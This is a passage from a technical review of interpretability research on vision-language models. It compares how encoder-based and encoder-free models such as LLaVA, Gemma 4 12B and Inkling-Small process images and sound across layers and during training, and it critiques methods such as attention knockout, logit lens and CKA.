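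They also trained versions of LLaVA that process images less. When visual tokens skipped the early layers and entered at layer 5, the average score was 53.3, slightly above the original. In another version, visual tokens could not attend to each other inside the language model. Its score stayed at 58.7 on general questions but fell from 54.0 to 37.2 on locating objects. CLIP seems to complete most of the visual processing needed for general questions, but not the processing needed to locate objects.

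An encoder-free model has no such finished description at its input. The vectors that enter Gemma 4 12B are weighted sums of pixel values, so there is little reason to expect them to lie near word embeddings. Skipping early layers is harmless in LLaVA but might remove part of the image recognition in Gemma. Dead tokens may also be absent, since Fan and colleagues trace them to the last layers of CLIP.

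A weaker version of the assumption could still be true. The image might become semantic at some layer inside the transformer, before the model uses it to answer. Two results together would show this. First, a probe on the visual tokens at that layer would identify objects about as well as a probe on a vision encoder's output. Second, blocking attention among the visual tokens in all later layers would not impair the model's answers to general questions.

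### The encoder and the language model can be studied apart

*Cross-modal Information Flow in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yadav and colleagues, 2024) explicitly assumes that image and text interact only in the language model, so it analyses only that component. The four LLaVA models it studies all use the same CLIP encoder.

The researchers applied attention knockout to six types of question about photographs, such as what a door is made of or which side of the bed it is on. The types averaged about 920 image-question pairs each, and the researchers kept only pairs that the model answered correctly. They blocked one route at a time over a window of nine layers and measured the change in the probability of the correct answer.

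In LLaVA-1.5-13B, blocking the question's positions from the image in roughly the first five layers lowered the answer's probability by about 60%. A second drop occurred around layer 10, averaging 21% for four of the six question types. Blocking the last position from the question lowered the probability by up to about 30% in the middle layers, while blocking it from the image made little difference. The image information therefore appeared to travel first to the question's words and then to the answer.

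Later work found much the same route elsewhere. According to *From Senses to Decisions* (2026), blocking this route in Qwen2.5-Omni 3B, which also processes sound, caused large drops, while blocking the direct route caused almost none. *How Vision Becomes Language* (2026) used information theory instead. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, the predictive information found only in the image representations declined with depth, while the information found only in the language representations rose sharply in late layers.

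None of these experiments examines what the encoder contributes. Huang and Wang (2026), in *Probing the "Conscious" Mind*, read both networks with a single tool. An encoder has no vocabulary, so the ordinary logit lens does not work on it. Huang and Wang instead estimate how a small change at layer $\ell$, in either network, affects the language model's final state $h_L$. They average this effect over many examples and use the result to translate activations into word scores:

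$$J_\ell = \mathrm{mean}\left(\frac{\partial h_L}{\partial h_\ell}\right), \qquad \text{scores} = W_U\,\mathrm{Norm}\big(J_\ell\,(h_\ell - \mu_\ell)\big)$$

Here $W_U$ is the output layer's matrix and $\mu_\ell$ is the average activation over ordinary photographs. Subtracting $\mu_\ell$ removes words such as "photo" and "image", which otherwise rank high for every picture.

Researchers showed Qwen3-VL-8B 128 images of 32 kinds of object, without a question, and recorded how high the object's name ranked in the encoder, connector and language model. The names became readable towards the end of the encoder and remained so through the connector. They became harder to read at the start of the language model, so the language model does not simply continue from where the encoder stopped. In later layers, they became more readable than they had ever been in the encoder.

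The dip may not be a loss of information, because the early layers may hold the names in a form that an averaged linear map cannot decode. Huang and Wang tested nine models and describe the dip in only some of them, including the 8B and 32B versions of Qwen3-VL. In DeepSeek-VL2 Small, object names stayed hard to decode throughout.

A steering experiment raises a different doubt. Deng, Ju and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Probing for Internal Visual Representations in Multimodal Large Language Models*, built a vector for each concept from 100 pairs of images, one with the concept and one without:

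$$v^\ell = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(h^\ell(x_i^{+}) - h^\ell(x_i^{-})\right)$$

For example, Deng and colleagues added the vector for "cat" to the residual stream at one layer and checked whether the model then mentioned a cat. For each category of concept, they recorded the layers where the vectors had the strongest effect. The pattern across layers was similar in the 4B and 27B versions of Gemma 3 but differed considerably between model families. They attribute this to the encoder, connector and training that models within a family share. If they are right, a finding about "layer 15 of the language model" depends partly on the encoder in front of it. However, the families also differ in their language models and data, and the experiment does not separate these causes.

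The contrast between concepts can also depend on the measure. Deng and colleagues report that physical objects are localised in a few layers and abstract concepts such as justice are spread over many. On their scale, where 1 means that all layers have an equal effect, objects average 0.071 and abstract concepts 0.429 when the measure is how often the model mentions the concept. When the measure is the increase in the word's score before the model picks a token, the values are 0.932 and 0.942, and the contrast disappears.

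An encoder-free model has no boundary between a vision network and a language network, so researchers can't replace one and keep the other. As long as the image comes before the question, they can still compute the visual tokens' activations once and reuse them for every question about the image. However, editing a layer's weights in Fuyu or Gemma 4 12B changes how that layer processes both images and text.

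A model without a separate encoder would still have something close to a border if its text could ignore the image in the first layers. Researchers could test this by blocking all text positions from attending to the visual tokens up to some layer $k$. If the answers stayed the same, they could treat the processing of visual tokens up to layer $k$ as an encoder. LLaVA would probably fail this test, given the large drop that Zhang and colleagues found in its first layers. But LLaVA's images have already passed through CLIP before they reach those layers, so a model without an encoder might behave differently.

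### Visual tokens come to resemble words with depth

In *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models*, Neo, Ong and colleagues (2024) applied the logit lens to the visual tokens of LLaVA 1.5. In 170 photographs with a large object, they measured the share of tokens covering the object that had its name as their top word. This share averaged 23.7% at each image's best layer, which was on average layer 25.7 out of 33. Some tokens decoded to something more specific than the object's name, such as "diam" on a sweater with a diamond pattern.

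The researchers were surprised that the method worked at all, because LLaVA is never trained to predict a word at an image position. They concluded that adapter-based models generally refine visual tokens towards words in their middle to late layers. The evidence from Qwen2-VL-2B was weaker, since its best layers were also late but only 6.5% of the tokens matched.

Fan and colleagues later got a different result by comparing visual tokens with the language model's input word embeddings instead of using the output layer. In LLaVA, about 2% of an object's tokens matched its name at the input. The share rose to about 10% after layer 7 and changed little from there. By this measure, the rise ends long before the layers Neo and colleagues found best.

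Krojer, Nayak and colleagues (2026), in *LatentLens*, argue that visual tokens should not be compared with lists of isolated words. They ran almost three million captions through the language model and stored the words' activations at several layers. They then searched for the stored activations most similar to each visual token. A patch of a building matched the word "stories" in a caption about a building with many stories, whereas the word alone would not show that it meant floors.

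GPT-5 judged whether at least one of the five closest words fitted the image, and its judgements agreed well with those of people. Averaged over 15 models and all layers studied, 68% of visual tokens passed this test, compared with 32% for the nearest input words and 24% for the logit lens. Most tokens passed even at the input, where they were most similar to text representations from the language model's middle layers, around layers 8 to 16. A rising logit lens curve is therefore partly an artefact, because the tokens are already meaningful at the input and the output layer becomes better able to decode them in later layers.

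The criterion was generous, since GPT-5 also accepted related ideas and things visible elsewhere in the image. Neo and colleagues counted only the object's name, so the 68% and the 23.7% are not comparable. Still, the result weakens the 2023 conclusion from GPT-J. Krojer and colleagues included DINOv2, which, like BEIT, learned without text, and most of its tokens also passed. Schwettmann and colleagues may have found no meaning at the input because they compared the tokens with isolated words.

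A rising curve is harder to interpret in an encoder-free model. In LLaVA, CLIP has already recognised much of the image before the language model's first layer, so the curve mostly shows that content changing form. Gemma 4 12B has no such encoder, so the same curve could show the model recognising the object, expressing it in a more word-like form, or both. In Chameleon and Emu3, the logit lens may also return image codes instead of words, because these models learned to predict the next image code at an image position.

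Running a probe and a lens on the same layers would separate these possibilities. If objects can already be identified with the probe at an early layer, and the match with words keeps improving in later layers while the probe's score stays flat, then visual tokens become more like words with depth. If both improve together, the lens may only be tracking object recognition. Using stored activations like those in *LatentLens* alongside the logit lens would help avoid mistaking a poor fit with the output layer for a lack of meaning.

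### Information about an object sits at the patches that show it

Patches exchange information inside CLIP, so the visual token at a cat's position may not be the one that represents the cat. To test whether it is, Neo and colleagues selected 4,318 photographs with a small object that covered about 2 to 4% of the image. They kept a photograph only if LLaVA identified the object and failed to do so when noise covered the object. They then replaced selected visual tokens with an average token from other images and checked whether the model still identified the object.

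| Tokens replaced in LLaVA 1.5 | Average number | Lost in descriptions | Lost in yes/no questions | Lost in open questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object only | 12.6 | 33.3% | 15.4% | 33.3% |
| Object and adjacent tokens | 33.4 | 71.8% | 51.3% | 86.7% |
| Highest attribution scores | 40 | 48.7% | 35.9% | 50.0% |
| Random | 40 | 2.4% | 0% | 0% |

The percentages are shares of initially correct answers that became wrong. The attribution scores come from integrated gradients, a standard method for estimating which inputs matter most to an output. Replacing the object's tokens and their neighbours did more damage than replacing a larger number of high-scoring tokens. Replacing the object's tokens alone did less than half as much damage in descriptions, so the information is near the object but spreads past its edges.

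LLaVA 1.5 may have been tested on only a small part of the dataset, which would make its figures for descriptions and yes/no questions less reliable than the dataset's size suggests. These figures are all consistent with a sample of about 40 images (71.8% is 28 out of 39). A second model, LLaVA-Phi, showed the same pattern of results with even larger losses, and its yes/no figures are consistent with a sample of several hundred.

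Zhang and colleagues found that in the first layers, the question's positions depended mostly on patches outside the objects the question mentions. Around layer 10, these positions depended mostly on the patches that contain those objects. Fan and colleagues give a reason to be cautious about what a patch contains. When they drew letters on a background of a different colour, LLaVA often gave the background colour as the letters' colour.

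The two 2024 studies also had different results on how information leaves the patches. Neo and colleagues found that performance fell to 67% of its original level when they stopped the last position from attending to the object's tokens and their neighbours in every layer, which suggests that the information takes a direct route to the last position. Zhang and colleagues found that it went through the question.

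Salazar, Frank and colleagues (2026) largely resolved this with activation patching in *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models*. They gave Qwen3-VL-4B one image and overwrote the activations at the question's positions with those from a run on another image. When the task was to name an object in a photograph, 96.7% of answers matched the input image, so the model was reading the visual tokens directly. For spatial relations, 91.4% matched the other image, so the model was relying on the question positions. Listing the possible answers in the prompt made object naming rely more on information routed through the text.

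When Salazar and colleagues blocked the direct route instead, object naming did not get worse, even though patching had shown that the model normally uses this route. The model had switched to the other route. Attention knockout can therefore show what a model can do without a connection, but not whether it normally uses that connection. The same limit applies to the test for a border in an encoder-free model, where unchanged answers would show only that the text does not need the image in the early layers.

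The original replacement test is uninformative for Gemma 4 12B because each visual token comes from the pixels of one patch. Replacing the tokens over a cat would be equivalent to painting over the cat in the photograph. If the photographs are chosen because the model fails when noise covers the object, that choice almost guarantees that the test will succeed.

The tokens have to be replaced deeper in the network, at a layer where a probe can already decode the object's identity. If the model loses the correct answer when the object's tokens are replaced there, but not when the same number of random tokens are, the assumption holds at that depth. A small drop in accuracy would need a second check, because the text tokens may have received the object's information at an earlier layer. Causal attention could also shift where that information is located. In Fuyu, a patch at the top of a cat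 cannot attend to the patches below it, so the information that the object is a cat might collect in the cat's last patches.

### A text-only parent model exists for comparison

The language model in an adapter-based model usually existed before the images came. Schwettmann and colleagues built their main experiment on this fact. For each photograph, they looked for neurons in GPT-J's MLPs that contributed to the main noun $c$ of the caption. They scored each neuron $k$ by multiplying its activation by its influence on the noun's score $y_c$:

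$$g_{k,c} = Z_k \,\frac{\partial y_c}{\partial Z_k}$$

They then passed the neuron's output weights through GPT-J's output layer to see which words the neuron promotes. One neuron in layer 14 responded to horses in photographs and promoted words such as "horses", "racing" and "ponies". Most of the top neurons were in layers 5 to 10 of 28. Switching off up to 6,400 of the highest-scoring neurons, about 1.4% of all MLP neurons in GPT-J, lowered the probability of the noun by 80% on average. Switching off the same number of randomly chosen neurons in the same layers had little effect.

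GPT-J's weights never changed, so these neurons must have learned their role from text, and the linear layer learned to activate them. This conclusion requires having the original language model. Other methods require it too, including transferring task vectors from a language model to the multimodal model built from it and reusing sparse autoencoders trained on the original model's text activations.

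Even with an encoder, the comparison is often less clean. If developers retrain the language model together with the connector, a neuron's role may have changed. Some encoder-based models may have no text-only parent to compare against. Google DeepMind kept the vision encoders of its larger Gemma 4 models frozen throughout pre-training, which suggests that these language models saw images from early on.

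Whether a model has a parent depends on how developers trained it, not on whether it has an encoder. EVE and EVEv2 have a parent, but Gemma 4 12B, Inkling, Chameleon and Emu3 do not. In the latter four, a neuron that responds to a photograph of a horse and promotes the word "horse" may have learned from images and text at the same time. Schwettmann and colleagues asked in 2023 whether similar neurons would emerge if raw pixels replaced the encoder.

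Researchers could directly test whether EVE reuses what its parent model, Vicuna, learned from text. They would find the neurons that contribute to EVE's captions and look up the same neurons in Vicuna. If those neurons promote the same words in Vicuna, and switching them off in EVE removes those words from the captions, then EVE has reused what Vicuna learned. For a model trained from scratch, the closest substitute for a parent would be a copy trained in the same way on text alone, or a checkpoint saved before training on images began. Neurons in separate training runs do not line up one to one, so researchers using a copy would have to match its neurons to the original model's by what they do.

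## Do the early layers take over the encoder's job?

A vision encoder finishes processing the image before any text can influence it. If the early layers of an encoder-free model work the same way, researchers could treat those layers as the encoder and keep many of the methods built for adapter-based models. Harwath and colleagues argue that the early layers do work this way and call them an implicit encoder.

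Their evidence comes from Gemma 4 12B, which has 48 layers, and from a smaller version of Inkling. Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling-Small Model Card* (2026) lists 42 layers and 276 billion parameters, of which 12 billion are active for each token. Both models accept sound as well as images and text, and the most detailed results are about speech.

An implicit encoder has to process the image without relying on the text, and it has to turn pixels into something the later layers can use. A model could do either without the other, so each needs its own evidence.

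### The same image beside different text

Harwath and colleagues took 797 captioned photographs from the COCO dataset and ran each one through the models, preceded by blank text, its own caption, or a caption from another photograph. They used 60 wrong captions per photograph and averaged the resulting activations. They then used CKA to compare the visual tokens at every layer with those from the blank-text run. If the text has no influence, the score is 1.

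In Gemma 4 12B, the score stays close to 1 until layer 12 and then drops rapidly. In Inkling-Small, the visual tokens hardly change until layer 10 and change only slightly after that.

The test works only if the caption comes before the image. Gemma's standard format puts text first, then images, then sound, so the visual tokens can attend to the caption. If the image came first, the mask would prevent this, and the score would be 1 at every layer regardless of what the model had learned.

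A second test used 1,000 recordings of read speech. The reference run paired each recording with an unrelated sentence and a picture of a black-to-white gradient. The other runs replaced the sentence with an instruction to transcribe the speech or to recognise the emotion in it, replaced the gradient with a photograph, or did both. Gemma's scores for the audio tokens stayed well above 0.9 until layer 12 and then declined gradually. Inkling-Small's stayed very high except for a small dip at layer 14 and a large drop at the last layer.

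### What a high CKA score can hide

CKA cannot detect some effects of context. If an instruction adds the same vector $v$ to the activations of every recording, the matrix $X$ becomes $X + \mathbf{1}v^{\top}$, and CKA removes $v$ when it subtracts the mean of each column. The instructions in the speech test were apparently the same for all recordings, so a signal meaning "transcribe this" could have reached every audio token without lowering the score. Averaging over 60 wrong captions causes a similar problem, because the average keeps mainly what the captions have in common. The run with each photograph's own caption is more informative because every image has a different text.

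Even effects that differ from image to image can be hard to see. Suppose the photographs vary along one direction of the residual stream with variance 1, and the captions add unrelated variation along a perpendicular direction with variance $e$. The score is then

$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1+e^2}}$$

With $e = 0.1$ this gives 0.995, and the score falls to 0.9 only when $e$ reaches about 0.48. A probe could read the caption's contribution perfectly in both cases. Gemma's scores for speech are therefore consistent with a good deal of mixing in the first 12 layers. Its scores for images are closer to 1, so they allow for less mixing.

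### Running each modality alone

A more direct test is to prevent the mixing and see whether the answers get worse. Harwath and colleagues did this with OmniBench, a set of 1,142 multiple-choice questions, each about an image and a sound recording and designed to require both. They ran the text, the image and the recording through the model in three separate passes, with padding in place of the missing parts so that every token kept its position. They saved the activations after layer $L$, joined them in the usual order and ran the remaining layers as normal.

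When the models process everything together, Gemma answers 40.4% of the questions correctly and Inkling-Small answers 43.8%. Both stay near these scores if they process the parts separately at first and start processing them together by about layer 12. If they start later, Gemma falls to 25%, the score expected from guessing, and Inkling-Small falls to about 37%.

This test is close to the border test suggested earlier, in which text positions cannot attend to the image up to some layer, but it is stricter because it also stops the image from attending to the text. It is better evidence than the CKA scores because it measures answers, but it rests on fewer questions than it seems to. If Gemma can solve some questions and picks answers at random for the rest, an accuracy of 40.4% means it can solve about 21% of them, or roughly 235 questions. Each score also has a sampling error of nearly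 3 points in either direction, though comparing runs on the same questions reduces this. The test could easily have missed a small loss from separate processing.

Inkling-Small's 37% is difficult to interpret without knowing its accuracy on the questions alone. If the image and the recording merge with the text only near the end, the position that produces the answer has received little besides text before then. An accuracy of 37% at that point would suggest that Inkling-Small can often pick the right option from the wording, and that only about 7 of its 43.8 points depend on the image and the recording.

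Unchanged answers also do not prove that a model keeps the modalities separate when it can mix them. When Salazar and colleagues blocked the route that Qwen3-VL-4B normally used for naming objects, the model switched to another, and Gemma might do something similar.

Encoder-based models can also mix image and text late. *Visual Instruction Tuning Aligns Modalities through Abstraction* (2026) reports that LLaVA-OneVision, a later model in the LLaVA family, processes each modality separately in early layers 6 to 12. Blocking attention between image and text in those layers did not affect performance, but removing the visual embeddings greatly reduced it. LLaVA, by contrast, processes the image and exchanges information with the text at the same time. Because LLaVA-OneVision has a vision encoder, late mixing alone does not show that a model is making up for the lack of one.

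### Inkling's boundary tokens

The two tests seem to contradict each other for Inkling-Small. Its image and audio tokens hardly change with context, yet keeping the modalities apart beyond layer 12 makes its answers worse. To find out what was missing, Harwath and colleagues compared each kind of token in the joint run and the separate runs. The image, audio and question tokens stayed similar at all depths, but the boundary tokens between them became much less similar after layer 12. They conclude that Inkling-Small stores its cross-modal context mainly in the boundary tokens.

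A boundary token is a convenient place to store context because it has no content of its own to preserve and every later position can attend to it. Chameleon's end-of-image token has a related role in passing image information to the text. Inkling's short convolutions may also help. Each combines a position with the three before it, according to Raschka, and Hugging Face says that Inkling-Small has the same architecture. A boundary token comes right after the last patches of an image or the last moments of a recording, so the convolutions can bring information into it without attention.

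However, CKA probably exaggerates the contrast. Visual tokens differ greatly from one photograph to the next, and this variation dominates their score. A given boundary token starts with the same embedding in every input, and CKA subtracts whatever all inputs share, so the token's score depends only on what it has picked up from other positions. The same amount of context could lower a boundary token's score a lot while leaving a visual token's score near 1. Inkling-Small's visual tokens may therefore hold more context than their scores suggest.

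Activation patching could settle the question. Researchers would merge the parts late, which lowers accuracy to 37%, and then copy in only the boundary tokens' activations from the joint run. If accuracy returned to about 44%, those activations would contain the missing information. If copying the image and audio tokens' activations worked better, the CKA scores would have been misleading.

### Do the early layers recognise objects?

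Ogata and Nakashima provide the best evidence that recognition happens in the transformer. They call the same idea a virtual encoder. Their 31-concept classifier scores 8.4% on Gemma 4 12B's input and 95.5% at layer 21. Its score rises from 9.7% to 91.3% in Fuyu and from 23.5% to 92.6% in EVE. In Chameleon, the score also starts low, and it peaks at layer 8.

They also used CKA to compare each layer with the layers of the vision encoder DINOv2. The first layers of Gemma, EVE and Fuyu are most similar to layers 0 to 2 of DINOv2, and deeper layers are more similar to its later ones. The language model in the encoder-based Qwen3-VL starts out most similar to DINOv2's layer 19.

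To check whether Gemma's early layers process fine detail, Ogata and Nakashima blurred 60 images by removing their high spatial frequencies, which carry edges and textures. The CKA similarity between the sharp and blurred versions was 0.48 at layer 1 and 0.73 at layer 48, so fine detail matters most at the start. *How Far Are We from Removing the Visual Encoder?* found that visual tokens also move away from their input values much earlier in a model without an encoder.

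Harwath and colleagues then measured how good the implicit encoder is by testing Gemma's first 12 layers on ten image tasks from MIEB, a standard benchmark, without training the model further. Layer 10 did best overall. The table shows results for some of the tasks as percent accuracy, except for dog-breed clustering, which has its own score from 0 to 100.

| Task | Gemma 4 12B, layer 10 | SigLIP2-base | DINOv2-base |
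|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images (EuroSAT) | 83.2 | 86.4 | 81.7 |
| Tissue samples (PatchCamelyon) | 72.7 | 73.5 | 72.7 |
| Textures (DTD) | 71.9 | 79.5 | 75.9 |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 48.1 | 80.8 | 53.5 |
| Pet breeds (OxfordPets) | 53.7 | 92.9 | 94.1 |
| Dog breeds, clustering | 50.4 | 79.6 | 85.7 |
| Average of all ten tasks | 58.4 | 73.6 | 70.1 |

Layer 10 is about as good as DINOv2 on satellite images and tissue samples but far behind on animal breeds. The two breed tasks account for about two thirds of the gap in the averages. This is a modest result for a stack of layers with far more parameters than either encoder.

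Fine distinctions between breeds may form after layer 12, where Harwath and colleagues stopped testing. The peak at layer 21 in the 31-concept test fits this idea, though it is odd that layers 11 and 12 did worse than layer 10. Alternatively, Gemma may never represent breeds as clearly as DINOv2 does. Running the breed tasks on all 48 layers would help decide between these explanations.

### From sound to sentences

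The order in which information appears is much clearer for speech. Harwath and colleagues measured how strongly each layer's audio activations correlate with descriptions of the same speech at different levels, from acoustics to sentence meaning. They used projection-weighted canonical correlation analysis, which finds matching directions in two sets of data and averages their correlations, giving more weight to directions that account for more of the activations.

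Gemma receives the raw sound wave in 40-millisecond pieces. By layer 3, its activations have a similarity of 0.95 to the energy in different frequency bands, which many speech systems compute before any neural network is involved. Similarity to phones, the individual sounds of speech, peaks at layer 8. Similarity to word identity, word meaning and part of speech peaks at layer 9. Similarity to the meaning of the whole sentence starts to rise steadily at layer 10 and stays high through the rest of the model. Inkling-Small follows the same order, with phones peaking at layer 7 and words at layer 9.

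Dedicated speech encoders such as HuBERT develop in a similar order, but they keep information about phones after the peak. In Gemma and Inkling-Small, the measured similarity drops quickly. The first 12 layers of both models do well on tasks that need one summary per recording. Gemma scores 96.8% at spotting keywords, against 95.3% for HuBERT Large. Both are weaker at tasks that need moment-to-moment detail. In transcription, the word error rate is 9.6% with Gemma's layers, 19.1% with Inkling-Small's and 3.6% with HuBERT's. The complete Gemma 4 12B also transcribes worse than the smaller Gemma 4 models that have audio encoders, according to figures that Harwath and colleagues cite.

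They also tried to extract the audio encoder by training narrower 12-layer networks on about 8,000 hours of audio to reproduce the activations of Gemma's first 12 layers. A network with 200 million parameters, about 7% of the 2.73 billion in the original layers, slightly outperformed those layers at spotting keywords and identifying speakers, but its word error rate was higher, at 12.0%.

Audio encoding therefore needs much less capacity than 12 layers of Gemma provide. The small networks started from random weights and may have learned a different solution, so this doesn't show that 7% of Gemma's weights are dedicated to sound. A harder test would be to project a small network's output to the right width and feed it into Gemma at layer 13. If Gemma still answered questions about recordings, its implicit encoder would be replaceable, as a separate encoder is.

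No study this detailed exists for images. Ogata and Nakashima's classifier predicts only which object is present, and the tests on the ten image tasks stop at layer 12. Older image-recognition networks detect edges first, then textures, parts and whole objects. One could test for the same order in Gemma by labelling images at each of these levels and finding the layer from which each kind of label is easiest to predict.

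### Why layer 12?

Both models change at about layer 12, although one has 48 layers and the other 42. Harwath and colleagues suggest that mixing starts once the activations are abstract enough, but the attention pattern is another possible cause. In both models, five layers of sliding-window attention, which reaches back only a limited distance, alternate with one global layer that can reach the whole input. Google DeepMind says that Gemma 4 follows the pattern of Gemma 3, and the code documentation *gm.nn.Gemma3_4B* lists five local layers followed by a global one. Layer 12 should therefore be the second global layer in Gemma, and also in Inkling-Small if its pattern starts the same way.

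The window's length cannot directly explain the change in Gemma. kerasformers, which converted the model for another software library, lists a window of 1,024 tokens. An image takes up at most 280 tokens by default and a caption perhaps 20, so even the local layers can connect every part of the input. The scores also remain high at layer 6, which is global.

However, global layers differ from local ones in more than their reach. Their attention heads are twice as wide in the code that Hugging Face documents, and Google DeepMind gives them a different method of encoding position. Gemma may have learned from long inputs to use its global layers to connect distant parts of an input, and may keep doing so when the input is short.

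The published description is unclear about whether accuracy on OmniBench starts to fall when the parts merge after layer 12 or only when they merge after layer 13. If the fall starts with merging after layer 12, the model is missing something that layer 12, a global layer, would have added. If it starts only with merging after layer 13, the missing step belongs to a local layer. Blocking attention between modalities in layer 12 alone, and then in layers 13 to 17 alone, would show which layers mix the modalities.

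The window could matter more in Inkling-Small. If the researchers enlarged their photographs as Thinking Machines Lab does, a typical COCO photograph would take up 768 tokens. If Inkling-Small also has the same 512-token window as the large Inkling, the last third of those tokens could not attend to a caption placed before the image in most layers. This may partly explain why Inkling-Small's visual tokens depend so little on the text.

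Sources also disagree about the attention mask within an image. Harwath and colleagues describe Gemma's attention as causal, but the code that Hugging Face documents uses a two-way mask for visual tokens by default, and the code is better evidence. The results on context hold under either mask, because both let visual tokens attend to the earlier caption but not to the later recording. The mask does affect what kind of encoder the layers can form, since only the two-way mask lets every patch attend to the whole image.

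Each audio token in Gemma, however, can attend only to what came before it. HuBERT uses sound from both directions, which may be one reason it is better at transcription. *Gemma 4 12B Unified (encoder-free audio)*, a report posted on Hugging Face by the user frandagostino, describes a related problem. Gemma understood a short recording that started about 400 tokens into the input, but not one that started at 560 or later. Images still worked at about 800 tokens, and two smaller Gemma 4 models with audio encoders understood the recording at every position tested. When frandagostino let the audio tokens attend to each other in both directions, most of Gemma's comprehension returned.

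This is weak evidence, because the user ran a compressed copy of the model in unofficial software and used synthetic speech. If others confirm the finding, it would be an important difference between the two kinds of encoder. A separate audio encoder gives the same output wherever the recording appears in a conversation, and an implicit one may not.

### Where does the encoder end?

Ogata and Nakashima found the border at yet another depth. They added strong noise to the visual tokens after one layer at a time and asked the model whether the thing in the image was alive. With noise at any layer up to about 20, Gemma did no better than always giving the more common answer, which is right 64.5% of the time. From layer 24 onwards, noise made almost no difference. In Chameleon, the transition came between layers 8 and 11. Changing the noise strength fourfold did not move Gemma's transition.

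| What changes | Gemma 4 12B | Inkling-Small | Chameleon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visual tokens start to depend on the text | Layer 12 | Layer 10, slightly | Not tested |
| Separate processing starts to cost accuracy | Layer 12 | Layer 12 | Not tested |
| Object concepts are easiest to read | Layer 21 | Not tested | Layer 8 |
| Noise on visual tokens stops mattering | Layers 23–24 | Not tested | Layers 8–11 |

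In Gemma, text starts to influence the visual tokens at layer 12, nine layers before object concepts are easiest to read. This gap doesn't show how much recognition happens in those layers, but some of it may happen while image and text are already mixing, which never occurs inside CLIP. Using layer 12 as a stand-in for an encoder's output may therefore mean studying an incomplete description of the image.

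The early layers can replace an encoder for some purposes. A researcher can compute an image's activations up to layer 12 without the text, store them and reuse them with different questions. The OmniBench results suggest that this will hardly worsen Gemma's answers. But the stored activations will not be equivalent to CLIP's output, as they may be less useful for telling breeds apart and may preserve small details better. *The Vision Encoder as a Privacy Boundary* (2026) found that visual tokens in Gemma 4 and Fuyu retain enough detail to reconstruct short pieces of text in an image, and that early-layer activations also expose such detail. The same method recovered no text from three encoder-based models.

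Gemma's implicit encoder also shares its weights with text processing, so researchers who edit these layers need to test the model on text alone afterwards. They need to find where the encoder ends in each new model, since treating the first 12 layers of Chameleon as its encoder would include layers where the relevant image information has already passed to the text tokens.

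## When in training does visual processing appear, and what comes last?

A model built on SigLIP 2 receives useful image features from its first training step. An encoder-free model starts with pixel values and layers that have never processed an image, so an implicit encoder like the one in Gemma 4 12B has to form during training. In two studies from the second half of 2026, researchers trained both kinds of model side by side and tracked what the encoder-free ones learned. Rough image statistics such as colour and texture came early, anything that depends on how the parts of an image fit together came later, and reading text in documents and screenshots came last.

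Both studies track the loss, the quantity that training minimises. For the text tokens $t_1, \dots, t_n$ that follow an image, it is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i}\ln p(t_i)$$

where $p(t_i)$ is the probability that the model gave to the correct token. The unit is the nat. A fall of 0.1 nats means that the probability of the correct token rose by about 10% on (geometric) average, and a fall of 0.69 nats means that it doubled.

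### A slow start and a sudden drop

*How Far Are We from Removing the Visual Encoder?*, by Lin Chen and colleagues, compares the two designs at 11 sizes, from 1.1 to 44 billion parameters. All the models use a mixture of experts, so only 71 million to 2.4 billion parameters are active for each token. At each size, one model uses SigLIP 2 as its vision encoder and the other has a patch projection like Gemma's. Both are trained on the same data, half plain text and half images with text, and receive the same number of visual tokens per image.

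The loss on image-text data fell smoothly in the encoder-based models, but in the encoder-free models it fell slowly at first and then sharply. In *What Does the Visual Encoder Buy?*, Ge, Li and Qiu (2026) recovered the data points from the published curves and located the sharp drop at 28 to 32 billion training tokens for every model with at least 6.1 billion parameters. The drop came later in smaller models, and the smallest still had not shown it after 95 billion tokens. It was between 0.18 and 0.40 nats, and was largest in the largest models.

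Chen and colleagues looked inside the 8-billion-parameter model before and after its drop. At layer 12, the share of attention going to visual tokens rose from 0.217 to 0.645, close to the level in the encoder-based model. Their explanation starts from the fact that the loss covers only text tokens. The attention output at a text position $r$ is $o_r = \sum_c A_{rc} v_c$, where $v_c$ is the vector that position $c$ contributes. The signal that training sends back to a visual token is therefore

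$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial v_c} = \sum_r A_{rc}\,\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial o_r}$$

If text tokens don't attend to a visual token, $A_{rc}$ is near zero and that token gets almost no training signal. The signal can also arrive through other visual tokens, but it still has to start at a text position. Early in training, visual tokens are uninformative, so text tokens barely attend to them and their representations improve slowly. Once they become slightly useful, text tokens attend to them more and learning speeds up. A pretrained encoder avoids this slow phase because its output is useful from the start.

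Chen and colleagues present this as a hypothesis, and the evidence for it is thin. The faster learning could have caused the rise in attention, rather than the reverse, and a share of 0.217 is low but far from zero. A direct test would be to train the same model again with a signal that reaches the visual tokens without passing through the text. EVE's CLIP teacher provided such a signal, as does predicting the next image code in Chameleon and Emu3. If the hypothesis is right, most of the slow phase should disappear.

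### What changes inside the transformer

Chen and colleagues made three further measurements to see how the transformer replaces the encoder. The first was the cosine similarity between each token's activation at every layer and its value at the input. It produced the earlier finding that visual tokens change sooner without an encoder. Text tokens followed almost the same path in both designs, and the pattern held in models with 20, 24 and 28 layers. This fits the idea of an implicit encoder, but cosine similarity shows only that the early layers rewrite the visual tokens, not what information they write into them.

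They also retrained the encoder-free models with causal attention among the patches, as in Fuyu. These models needed only about 1% more compute to reach the same loss on image-text data, though the disadvantage grew with scale. *From Pixels to Words* found a larger effect in small versions of NEO. Letting patches attend in both directions raised the average score on ten benchmarks from 40.3 to 44.0 with NEO's own encoding of height and width, but only from 39.1 to 39.8 with ordinary one-dimensional positions. Two-way attention may help mainly when the model also encodes each patch's two-dimensional position.

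Expert routing was the third measurement. If expert $e$ receives $n_e$ tokens and the average expert receives $\bar{n}$, the imbalance is

$$\mathrm{MaxVio} = \frac{\max_e n_e - \bar{n}}{\bar{n}}$$

In the four largest sizes, models without an encoder had a higher imbalance for visual tokens but not for text tokens. Some experts may therefore have specialised in vision. But the imbalance was higher throughout training, so it cannot explain the timing of the drop, and the formula does not measure whether the busy experts also process text.

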